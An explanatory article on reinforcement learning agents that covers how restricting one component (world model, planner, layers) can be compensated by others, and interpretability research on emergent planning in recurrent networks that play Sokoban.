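# What happens when one part of a reinforcement learning agent is restricted: can the other parts make up for it?

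## What are the parts of an agent, and what counts as one making up for another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and chess and to control robots. An agent can be a single neural network, but many designs combine several parts: one that picks actions, one that estimates future reward, one that predicts what an action will lead to, a search procedure that uses those predictions, and a memory of past observations.

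The parts of an agent overlap in what they can do. If an engineer shrinks or removes one, the agent may lose everything that part supplied, or the other parts may take over some of its work. The outcome affects how little computation an agent can run on, since a smaller network or a shorter search uses less. It also affects what an outsider can infer from the agent's design, because an agent designed without a planner may still do something like planning.

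### One maze, five parts

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the problem as a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The state is the environment's current situation.

A robot stands at a fork in a maze. The left corridor reaches the exit in 15 steps and the right one in 17. The state is the square the robot stands on, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Without discounting, both routes give the same total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the left route is worth 0.99^15, or about 0.86, and the right route 0.99^17, or about 0.84. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, and the agent's task is to maximize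 its expected return. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and it is 0 in both corridors, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

A policy maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over actions. A good policy for this maze gives "left" a probability near 1 at the fork. Using the policy is quick because it takes only one look-up or one pass through a network. But if someone blocks the left corridor, the robot keeps turning left until further training changes the policy.

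A value function estimates the expected return from each state, such as 0.86 at the fork, 0.87 one square down the left corridor and 0.85 one square down the right. The robot can use these values to choose a move only if it can predict which square each move leads to. An action-value function, Q(s, a), removes that need by giving a separate estimate for each action a in each state s, here 0.86 for "left" and 0.84 for "right". A richer value function can therefore partly replace a world model.

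The world model predicts the next state and the reward. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible futures. Here it simulates both corridors, finds that the left takes 15 steps and the right takes 17, and picks the left. Once the world model includes the new wall, the planner picks the right-hand corridor at its next decision. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this fast adaptation as a key advantage of planning at the moment of choice, provided the model is accurate.

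Memory matters when the robot sees only what is in front of it. Suppose the maze has two forks that look identical, but the exit is to the left at one and to the right at the other. No fixed response to the current view is right at both, so the robot needs some record of where it has been. Murphy describes two common ways to provide one. The policy can take the last few observations together as input, or it can use a recurrent network, whose internal state carries a summary of the past from step to step. The first method fails if the observation that distinguishes the forks came before those last few.

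A robot may therefore turn left at the fork because its policy favours left, because its Q-values do, because a planner has just counted the steps and found left shorter, or because its memory holds an earlier trip. An observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which of these caused it.

### With and without a world model

A model-free agent is designed without an explicit world model and learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. A model-based agent has a world model, which it may learn or its designers may supply. Model-free methods can need very many interactions with the environment, which Murphy gives as the main reason to learn a model.

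The line between model-free and model-based agents is less clean than the names suggest. Many model-free agents store past transitions and train on them again. Murphy points out that in a small deterministic world, replaying a stored transition amounts to sampling one step from a learned model, so the store can count as a kind of world model. Training can also give a network abilities that nobody designed into it. For example, some networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban behave as if they plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the field's usual definition of planning requires an explicit world model, and adopts one that does not. In robotics, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) observes that end-to-end systems merge perception, planning and control into one model, but the robot still needs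 all three functions. A "part" can thus mean a module or a function, and compensation happens when engineers restrict a module but the agent can still perform its function.

An agent can use its world model to choose its next action, which is called decision-time planning. It can also use the model during training to improve its policy or value function, which is called background planning. Dyna (1990), the classic background planner, updates its value function on each real step and then on imagined steps drawn from the model. Background planning is a form of amortisation, which means doing computation during training so that less is needed at each decision.

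Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that decision-time planners adapt quickly to new situations but may do poorly when rewards are rare and far off, while background planners learn from less data but, like model-free agents, can fail in unfamiliar situations. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that background planning did better when they compared classical versions of the two, but decision-time planning did as well or better in modern versions. The timing of planning matters for substitution because a policy trained on a planner's output keeps some of that output after the planner is removed.

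Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the planner in the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It grows a tree of simulated futures from the current state, one simulation at a time. Each simulation descends the tree, and at every state s it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average return from earlier simulations that took action a in state s. N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the state and to the action. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability that the policy network gives to a, and c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The second term shrinks as an action is visited more, so the search begins with moves that have a high prior and shifts towards moves with a high average return. When a simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the search adds that state, estimates its value with the value function,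 and averages the result into Q for every action on the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent chooses an action using the Q-values or visit counts at the root. According to Murphy, the policy network in AlphaZero controls the breadth of the tree and the value function controls its depth. Restricting either network therefore also changes the search.

### Ways to restrict a part

Experimenters weaken a component in several ways:

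- They give it fewer parameters, or store each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation).
- They make the search shallower, so that it looks fewer steps ahead, or shorter, so that it runs fewer simulations.
- They cut the observations, by narrowing the agent's view or the stretch of past that it can remember.
- They train the part for less time or on less data.
- They remove it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes ablation, which isolates one component while the rest stays fixed, from sensitivity analysis, which varies a quantity such as how far ahead the world model simulates. Removing a component gives a single comparison, while varying a quantity shows how performance changes across a range of values. By varying two such quantities, an experimenter can estimate how much of one resource replaces a given amount of the other at equal performance.

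### Three measurements

Compensation is the recovery of lost performance through changes in, or greater use of, the parts that the experimenter did not restrict. Measuring it takes three scores. Let A be the score of the full agent. Let B be the score with the restriction in place and nothing else changed. Let C be the score of the restricted agent after its other parts have retrained or received more resources. The restriction costs A − B, compensation wins back C − B, and the recovered fraction is

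(C − B) / (A − B).

In a made-up example, the full agent scores 90, the restriction lowers its score to 40, and retraining the other parts raises it to 80. The agent regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, so the recovered fraction is 0.8.

The recovered fraction is not a standard measure in reinforcement learning, but research on language models uses the same formula under the name "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives this formula and credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023). In that setting, a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The weak model's score takes the place of B, and the score of a strong model trained on correct labels takes the place of A.

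The known defects of that ratio also apply when it is used for agents. It can exceed 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports 127 per cent for a student with 21.8 per cent accuracy, where the supposed ceiling was 19.6 per cent. The ratio also becomes meaningless if the baseline beats the ceiling, a case that *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) declares invalid. For an agent, this would happen if the restriction improved the score.

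One experiment from which all three scores can be read is that of Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization*. They took DINO-WM, a world model for planning from images, and rounded its weights from 32 bits to 8, 4 or 3 without retraining. The planner proposes action sequences, scores them with the world model and refines them over a number of iterations. These are success rates on Wall, a navigation task, under two of the rounding methods they tried:

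| World model | 0 iterations | 5 iterations | 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 bits, OMSE | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 4 bits, OmniQuant with grouped weights | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With OMSE at 5 iterations, A is 0.94 and B is 0.58. Raising the budget to 50 iterations gives a C of 0.82, so the recovered fraction is 0.24/0.36, or about two thirds. The full-precision agent gains nothing from the same increase, so the extra search is making up for the damaged model. If the full-precision agent had also improved, part of the gain would have been the ordinary benefit of more planning.

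That control matters for the OmniQuant row, where the success rate rises from 0.20 at 0 iterations to 0.94 at 50. Fu and colleagues cite this rise as a sign that the planner can partly compensate for errors in the model. But the full-precision agent also improves over that range, from 0.48 to 0.94. Scores taken at 0 iterations would give a recovered fraction of 2.6, most of which has nothing to do with the rounding. The fraction is exactly 1 when measured from 5 iterations, but this is hardly more informative because the whole loss is 0.02. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that each entry comes from 50 trials and that the loss is one trial.

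The formula also doesn't show which part of the agent produced the recovery. Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, compute an algebraically identical "fraction of damage removed" for low-precision world models, with a median of 95 per cent on one set of robot tasks. They obtained it by changing how the world model rounds its numbers, which repairs the restricted part and doesn't involve another part making up for it.

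### Two look-alikes

An agent may keep its score after losing a component because the task never needed that component, not because another part compensated. In a maze with a single corridor, for example, a robot does as well without a planner as with one. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments have this weakness. In their study of MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model, search at evaluation time improved performance substantially on only two of eight tasks.

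Alternatively, another part may already duplicate what the component does. If the policy turns left at a fork and the planner would also have chosen left, switching off the planner changes nothing, even though the planner works and the task involves a choice. In both cases B is close to A, and the recovered fraction is undefined or mostly noise. Disabling the suspected duplicate as well can distinguish the two cases. If disabling both parts lowers performance by far more than the sum of the losses from disabling each alone, each part was making up for the other when only one was disabled.

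Duplication can also be partial, in which case B already includes its effect. When researchers delete a component of a language model, other components often change immediately, without retraining, and partly preserve the behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this "self-repair" is not a response to damage. On a true-or-false task in four language models, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal from one or two key neurons and tracked 81 downstream units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal removed, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons' signal. These 52 were already opposing it in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the signal was removed. The paper did not test agents, but if agents behave similarly, A − B understates what a part contributed, and the recovered fraction misses whatever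 the other parts made up for immediately.

### Missing scores and hidden costs

Few published experiments report all three scores, so most of the evidence on compensation is indirect. A common kind of ablation study trains a new agent without the part and compares it with the full agent. The new agent's score is a C, because its remaining parts learned to work without the missing one, and the study has no B. Switching a part off in a trained agent gives A and B but no C.

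*Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) shows on a small scale that the timing of a restriction matters. It removed units from a network that learned to control a point mass and an inverted pendulum. When the units were removed before learning, the network learned a policy that took no account of them. When they were removed during or after learning, the network recovered promptly, but with a slightly sub-optimal policy. A recovered fraction should therefore be reported along with when the restriction began and how much retraining followed.

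The fraction should be reported alongside the resources the other parts used, because a high fraction means little if they used more than the restriction saved. In the Wall experiment, going from 5 iterations to 50 means ten times as many runs of the world model per plan, if the number of candidates and the planning horizon stay the same. Song and Lee timed a low-precision version of a different world model and found that it simulated futures 1.9 to 3.3 times faster than at full precision. The two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but at similar speeds the tenfold search would take more time than the lower precision saved, and the only gain would be lower memory use. A high fraction also doesn't show that some total stays constant while work moves between parts. That is a separate claim, which one proposal frames in terms of optimisation power, the degree to which an agent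 pushes outcomes towards those it prefers.

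## Does a network with no planner behave as if it plans?

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents that had no world model or search procedure and tested whether they would still behave like planners. The usual definition of planning would have excluded these agents, so the DeepMind team judged them by their behaviour. They reasoned that an agent that plans should generalise to unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when it has more time to compute.

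### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box that touches the right-hand wall can never move left again. If its target is not along that wall, the level is lost. A box in a corner cannot move at all. An agent that goes for the nearest reward, by pushing the closest box onto the closest target, may block another box's route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

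Guez and colleagues used 10 × 10 boards with four boxes. The agent saw the whole board and had 120 steps. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 1 for each box it took off a target and a small amount for each step. They generated 900,000 training levels and kept other levels for testing, so memorising solutions would not help. They called these levels "unfiltered", and built a medium and a hard set from levels that trained networks had failed.

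### The network and its training

The team's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), builds on the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. An ordinary LSTM stores its state as a flat list of numbers, while a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM) stores a set of numbers for each position on a grid and updates each position from its neighbourhood. In Sokoban, the state therefore has the same layout as the board.

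In DRC(D,N), D is the number of ConvLSTM layers in a stack, and N is the number of times the network runs the whole stack at each time step. Let f be one pass through the stack, i_t the encoded image at time t, and s_{t−1} the state left over from the previous step. With N = 3, the new state is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

All three passes use the same weights and the same image. DRC(3,3) therefore applies nine layers in sequence before each move but stores the weights of only three. The network carries s_t into the next time step, so computation done before one move can still be useful several moves later.

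A small output network turns the state into a policy and a value estimate. Guez and colleagues trained everything with an ordinary actor-critic method, which learns the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) together. If the agent took action a_t, the return was g_t and the critic had predicted v_t, training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t).

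The learning rule makes actions more likely when they turn out better than predicted. It contains no term for predicting the next board or comparing sequences of moves.

### Performance against agents with planning built in

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with generic networks and with three agents that have planning in their design. I2A simulates futures with a learned world model, here 15 steps long, and passes the results to its policy. ATreeC has the structure of a search tree inside its network, and the value iteration network (VIN) has layers that imitate a classical planning algorithm. These are the shares of unfiltered test levels that each agent solved:

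| Agent | Parameters (millions) | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

The agent with no planner came first, and its lead was largest early in training. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of having a planner, because the agents differ in many other ways. The VIN has about a thirtieth of the DRC's parameters. I2A had to learn its world model during the same training run, whereas its original developers trained the model beforehand, used an endless supply of new levels, and reported 90 per cent. The VIN's built-in planning structure suited a simpler task, finding a way through a 32 × 32 grid, and gave it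 a head start. After 1 million steps, the VIN solved 80 per cent of levels and DRC(3,3) solved 30 per cent. DRC(3,3) caught up with longer training, and by 10 million steps it solved 99 per cent and the VIN solved 97 per cent.

Stronger planners have since narrowed the gap in Sokoban. *Thinker* (2023) introduced an agent that learns to consult a learned world model before it acts. After 20 million frames, this agent solved 88 per cent of levels, the DRC 80 per cent, and the other agents, including MuZero and the model-based Dreamer-v3, at most 21 per cent. After 50 million frames, the Thinker agent solved 95 per cent, the DRC 93 per cent, and the others at most 45 per cent. The DRC's results came from the 2019 paper. Fifty million frames is a twentieth of the training in the table above, so the comparison mostly measures speed of learning. A DRC can learn faster than several agents with explicit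 planners, though not faster than the best of them.

### Generalisation from few levels and to more boxes

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on a training set cut to 10,000 levels. The share of levels solved was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels for DRC(3,3), and 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1). The larger network generalised better, even though it might have been expected to memorise more. It has only about 300,000 more parameters but does about three times as much computation, so the extra computation is a plausible reason for the difference, although the experiment changed both at once.

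The team also tested the networks on levels with up to seven boxes, after training them on levels with four. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5 per cent and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5 per cent. The original I2A paper had reported a loss of 34 per cent in the same set-up.

### More time to think

In the third test, the team gave trained networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. During these steps, the network processed the same image repeatedly and its actions had no effect. The DRC networks improved by about 5 per cent on medium levels, while the flat LSTM did not improve.

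Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and got almost the same result. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, although the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer optimal solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. So the thinking time mainly prevented greedy moves that made the level unsolvable.

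Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops start within the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent afterwards followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The loops apparently give the agent time to compute, and ordinary reward training was enough to produce this behaviour.

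*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), a theoretical paper, concludes that thinking emerges only if the initial policy already contains sub-policies that thinking can trigger. The DRC result is a little hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because the network learned Sokoban from scratch. Perhaps the relevant "initial" policy is the one the network had reached partway through training, when its recurrent computation had become good enough for pausing to help.

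### Layers, repeats and carried state

Unlike a plain feedforward network of its size, DRC(3,3) runs its stack of layers repeatedly, carries a state between moves, and arranges that state to match the layout of the board. Guez and colleagues tried to find out how much each of these features matters.

The first comparison was between networks that all use nine layer applications per time step. DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times. DRC(1,9) has only as many parameters as DRC(1,1), so repetition could not fully make up for the missing capacity. DRC(9,1), which runs nine separate layers once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but performed about as well in the end, and it solved slightly more of the medium levels (94 per cent against 91.5). Repeating the stack within a time step therefore saves parameters and speeds up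 early learning, but separate layers can replace it.

Repetition worked better in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026), which ran a single transformer block up to 16 times per move, stopping when the action probabilities settled. On the same family of Sokoban levels, this looped network solved about twice as many levels as a network of 16 separate blocks, which had 16 times the parameters. A network that ran the block only once learned almost nothing. Unlike a small convolution, a transformer block can combine information from the whole board in one pass, which may be why one block was enough here and one ConvLSTM layer was not. The looped network also beat a DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had removed that DRC's carried state to match their own memoryless design, so the result doesn't show that the looped network would beat the full DRC.

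Recurrence alone was not enough either. The flat LSTM(3,3) had the same number of layers and repetitions as DRC(3,3) and slightly more parameters, yet solved only 74 per cent of levels. It compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers before the recurrent layers, so parts of its state no longer correspond to squares on the board. The gates seem to matter less, since a simpler gated version of the ConvLSTM with half the parameters performed almost as well as the original, though a version with no gates was unstable.

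To test the effect of the carried state, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents with and without it, at roughly equal computation per move, and varied the number of layers. At the smallest budget, agents with carried state did best with four layers, while those without it needed eight and still scored much worse. At the largest budget, agents without it were still improving at 16 layers, while those with it had levelled off by two to four. A two-layer agent and a four-layer agent had almost identical scores, although probes of the network's internal state suggested that the two-layer agent began a level with a less complete plan and caught up over the next few moves. Computation over several moves therefore made up for having fewer layers, which is a kind of compensation, but within one network rather than between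 separate modules.

### Beyond Sokoban

Guez and colleagues found similar patterns in other puzzles. In Boxworld, where the agent must open locked boxes in the right order, DRC solved about 80 per cent of levels after 200 million steps, compared with about 50 per cent for the best ResNet. However, several methods eventually came close to 100 per cent.

In 2026, Rusch and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 robot-arm tasks. The looped network succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time, the 16-block network 68.5 per cent and the single block 33.0 per cent. The first two results are close, which suggests that separate layers worked as well as repetition on these tasks. In one group of tasks, a button puzzle on a 3 × 3 grid, a single pass succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time and looping added less than two percentage points, so some tasks that look like planning problems need little extra computation.

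*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that see only a small window of a large arena and must find food, drink and rest while avoiding predators. A model-free recurrent agent first explored in widening loops and later returned to known food patches by direct routes. A feedforward network did much worse. This comparison cannot show whether the recurrent agent's apparent foresight comes from looking ahead or from remembering, because an agent in this arena needs memory just to know where the food is.

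### Planning or good habits?

An agent could pass many of these tests with learned rules of thumb, such as "never push a box into an empty corner". The ResNet's 96 per cent supports this concern, because the network carries no state between moves in which to develop a plan. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks (2020)* reached the same 96 per cent with another policy that had no recurrence across moves. Neither result rules out planning, because, as Guez and colleagues point out, a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single time step. The ResNet also needed about 26 times the DRC's parameters to get that close to the DRC's performance.

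The 2019 paper's appendix says that, to build the medium set, the team trained a DRC(1,1) and reset its state at every time step. This left one recurrent layer, run once per step, with no memory of earlier steps. That network still solved about 95 per cent of the easy, unfiltered levels. It can do very little looking ahead, so most of those levels probably don't require much of it, and a score of 99 per cent on them is weak evidence of planning. The medium levels are a better test because this network failed to solve them in ten attempts. But selecting levels this way also favours any network that does more computation or keeps its state between steps, even if it doesn't use either to plan.

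Generalisation is better evidence of planning than a high score. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that, on some problems, a policy with too little computation matches the best policy on every training task but fails on infinitely many longer ones. They also trained networks on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. A small network that repeated its computation learned faster than ordinary feedforward networks and ResNets on all five tasks and finished ahead on four. The theorem doesn't show that Sokoban is one of the problems it describes. The seven-box test is also less demanding than it sounds, because a rule about corners works for seven boxes as well as for four.

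The thinking-step result is harder to explain by fixed rules, because the agent's later choices improve even though the board does not change. But any process that takes several steps to settle would benefit from extra time, including one that only spreads information across the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on it. They also found that the benefit of extra thinking time on medium levels appeared within the first 70 million training steps, peaked at about 200 million and then slowly declined, perhaps because the network had developed better heuristics for when to think.

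*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the behavioural evidence as incomplete and uses a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. An agent with good enough heuristics could make the same moves without doing any of these things, so testing for them requires reading the network's internal state and altering it.

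## Is there a plan inside such a network, and how is it made?

A plan for a Sokoban level is a sequence of future moves. Researchers test whether a DRC has one by recording its internal state partway through a level and trying to predict the agent's later actions from that state.

### Reading a plan and testing whether the agent uses it

The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes numbers from inside a network as its input. Let g be the 32 numbers that one layer of a DRC stores for one square of the board. For each possible answer k, the probe has its own list of 32 weights, w_k, and computes the score

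l_k = w_k · g.

The probe outputs the k with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on recorded games, where they know what the agent went on to do, and then test the probe on other games. The probe can only multiply numbers by weights and add them up, so it can't find a route through a maze by itself. If it predicts the route well, the network has already done most of the computation needed to find that route.

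A probe can accurately read a plan from a network's internal state even if the network doesn't use that information to act. Researchers therefore also change the internal state so that the probe reads out a different plan, and see whether the agent follows it.

Taufeeque and colleagues built both requirements into a definition. Let z_t be the network's present state and s_k a possible future state of the board. The network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model m can predict the action the agent will take there,

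a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k),

and if changing z_t changes the agent's later actions in the way that m predicts. They define search separately, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A robot that carries written directions through a maze holds a plan but does no searching.

### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues probed a DRC(3,3) that they had trained on Sokoban for 250 million steps. They guessed that such a network would plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends on its neighbours and because the DRC's state has the same layout as the board. They looked for two concepts on every square:

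- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so the researchers could only fill them in after it ended.

The main probe took the network's 32 numbers for a single square as input, and a baseline probe took the game's description of the same square. The team scored both with macro F1, which combines, for each of the five values, the share of the probe's predictions that were right and the share of true cases it found, then averages the results over the five. Plain accuracy would have given a high score to a probe that always predicted "never", since the agent never visits most squares.

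The probes that read the network's state did far better than the baseline. Giving a probe a 3 × 3 patch of squares as input helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes that read the network's state. The network therefore seems to store information about what will happen at each square at that square's position, after bringing in information from elsewhere on the board.

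When the researchers drew the decoded values as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had gaps. During the first few steps of a level, several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a longer path replaced a short one that could not work, or a box's path switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues read these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. But these are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

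A measurement over 1,000 games gives firmer support to the idea that the plan improves gradually. The team held the agent still for five thinking steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over these passes, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better, although the board had not changed.

### Steering the agent

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, the team added a probe's weights for a chosen value to the network's state at a square:

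g′ = g + w_k.

They did this in levels with a short route and a long route. In one kind of level, the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other they were for pushing the last box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along it and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind, all rotations and reflections of 25 handmade designs, and repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

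| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions, with wide variation between runs. Some of the trained probes' success may therefore come from disrupting the short route rather than from inserting a new plan. But the trained probes succeeded much more often than the random vectors for the walking routes, and for the box routes in the last layer.

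The team also followed the plans through training by saving the network every million steps for the first 50 million. For each saved network, they measured how well a probe could decode the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. The two measurements rose together, as they should if the agent uses extra time to improve its plan. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because many abilities improve together early in training.

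### Plans on difficult levels

The steering tests used simple levels that the researchers had made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose team shared a member with the first, used the standard hard levels. Their best probe used the state of all three layers at a square to predict which way a box would leave that square. It was over 90 per cent accurate for moves up to 50 steps ahead, which is longer than the median solution to a training level (30 steps).

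To intervene, the researchers raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level and reduced its scores for the other answers to zero. The box then moved as intended in 49.3 per cent of about 24,000 cases. In some of the failures, the agent didn't make the push because it would have trapped the box against a wall. The researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent, but this test is easier because it allows three attempts, and it shows only how often the researchers could redirect a box at all, not how often they could send it in a particular direction.

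Interventions on the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent or more in the handmade levels, but the tests were different. In the handmade levels, the agent had a long walk and the researchers edited several squares of it, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square at ordinary moments in a game. Their later work suggests that the signals for the agent's direction matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

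Once the researchers stopped intervening, the network also usually replaced the edited plan with a better one and followed that. It apparently keeps revising its plan during the level.

### Pacing to gain time

The probes also help explain the loops that the agent sometimes walks early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point in other games. At the start of a loop, the plan's F1 score was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the matched steps. Plans improved faster during loops, with the score rising by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them. They also lengthened by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.

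Part of that difference may arise because a poor plan has more room for improvement. The network does the same amount of computation on every step, whether or not the agent is walking in a loop. Walking in a loop delays a push that the agent can't undo.

A retraining experiment tests more directly whether the pacing is purposeful. The original agent had to move on every step and received a penalty of 0.1 each time. The researchers trained new agents that could also stand still, with penalties for doing so ranging from 0.1 down to 0.05. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent in loops or standing still stayed roughly constant. Agents that were merely lost would have had no reason to replace loops with standing still. A few loops may still be accidental, since some remained even when the penalty for standing still was low.

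### One plan or several?

Both teams conclude that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it makes the plan. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't train a probe to find the value of each plan, and they found no sign of several plans existing at once. The network's thinking time also didn't track the effort of a standard search algorithm. The failed probe is weak evidence, because a network could store values in a form that a linear probe can't read.

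Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. An agent that draws up one route, detects a fault and repairs it can meet Bush and colleagues' standard for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues would call this "search" only if alternatives existed and the network chose between them by their predicted value. The remaining factual question is whether competing routes coexist inside the network and, if so, what selects one of them.

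### How paths grow

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues answered much of this question by examining the weights of the same network. The state of each of its three layers consists of 32 grids, called channels, for a total of 96. They found that many channels have a readable meaning. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong signal on a square means the agent will push a box off that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the period after that, so the network can store an earlier push and a different, later push for the same square.

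They called the 59 channels that carry routes "path channels". To find out how much the network depends on remembering these routes, they replaced the contents of the path channels with values the network had computed without memory of earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Replacing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels.

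The network builds a route by applying small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. Suppose a box stands on column 2 of an empty corridor and its target is on column 7. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so these are the squares that the box-right channel should mark. The process runs as follows:

1. The network's input layers place signals near the box and near the target.
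2. A forward extension kernel copies the signal from column 2 to column 3 and then to column 4. A backward kernel copies the signal from column 6 to column 5.
3. The two pieces meet and form one path.
4. Negative signals from the box and the target stop the path from running past its ends.

Each application of a kernel can extend a path by one square. Other kernels pass a signal from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the path turn. These turning kernels are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. The study compares the extension kernels to a transition model, the part of a planner that supplies the possible next states. The comparison is reasonable for the movement of a single box, because the kernels encode where the box can go next.

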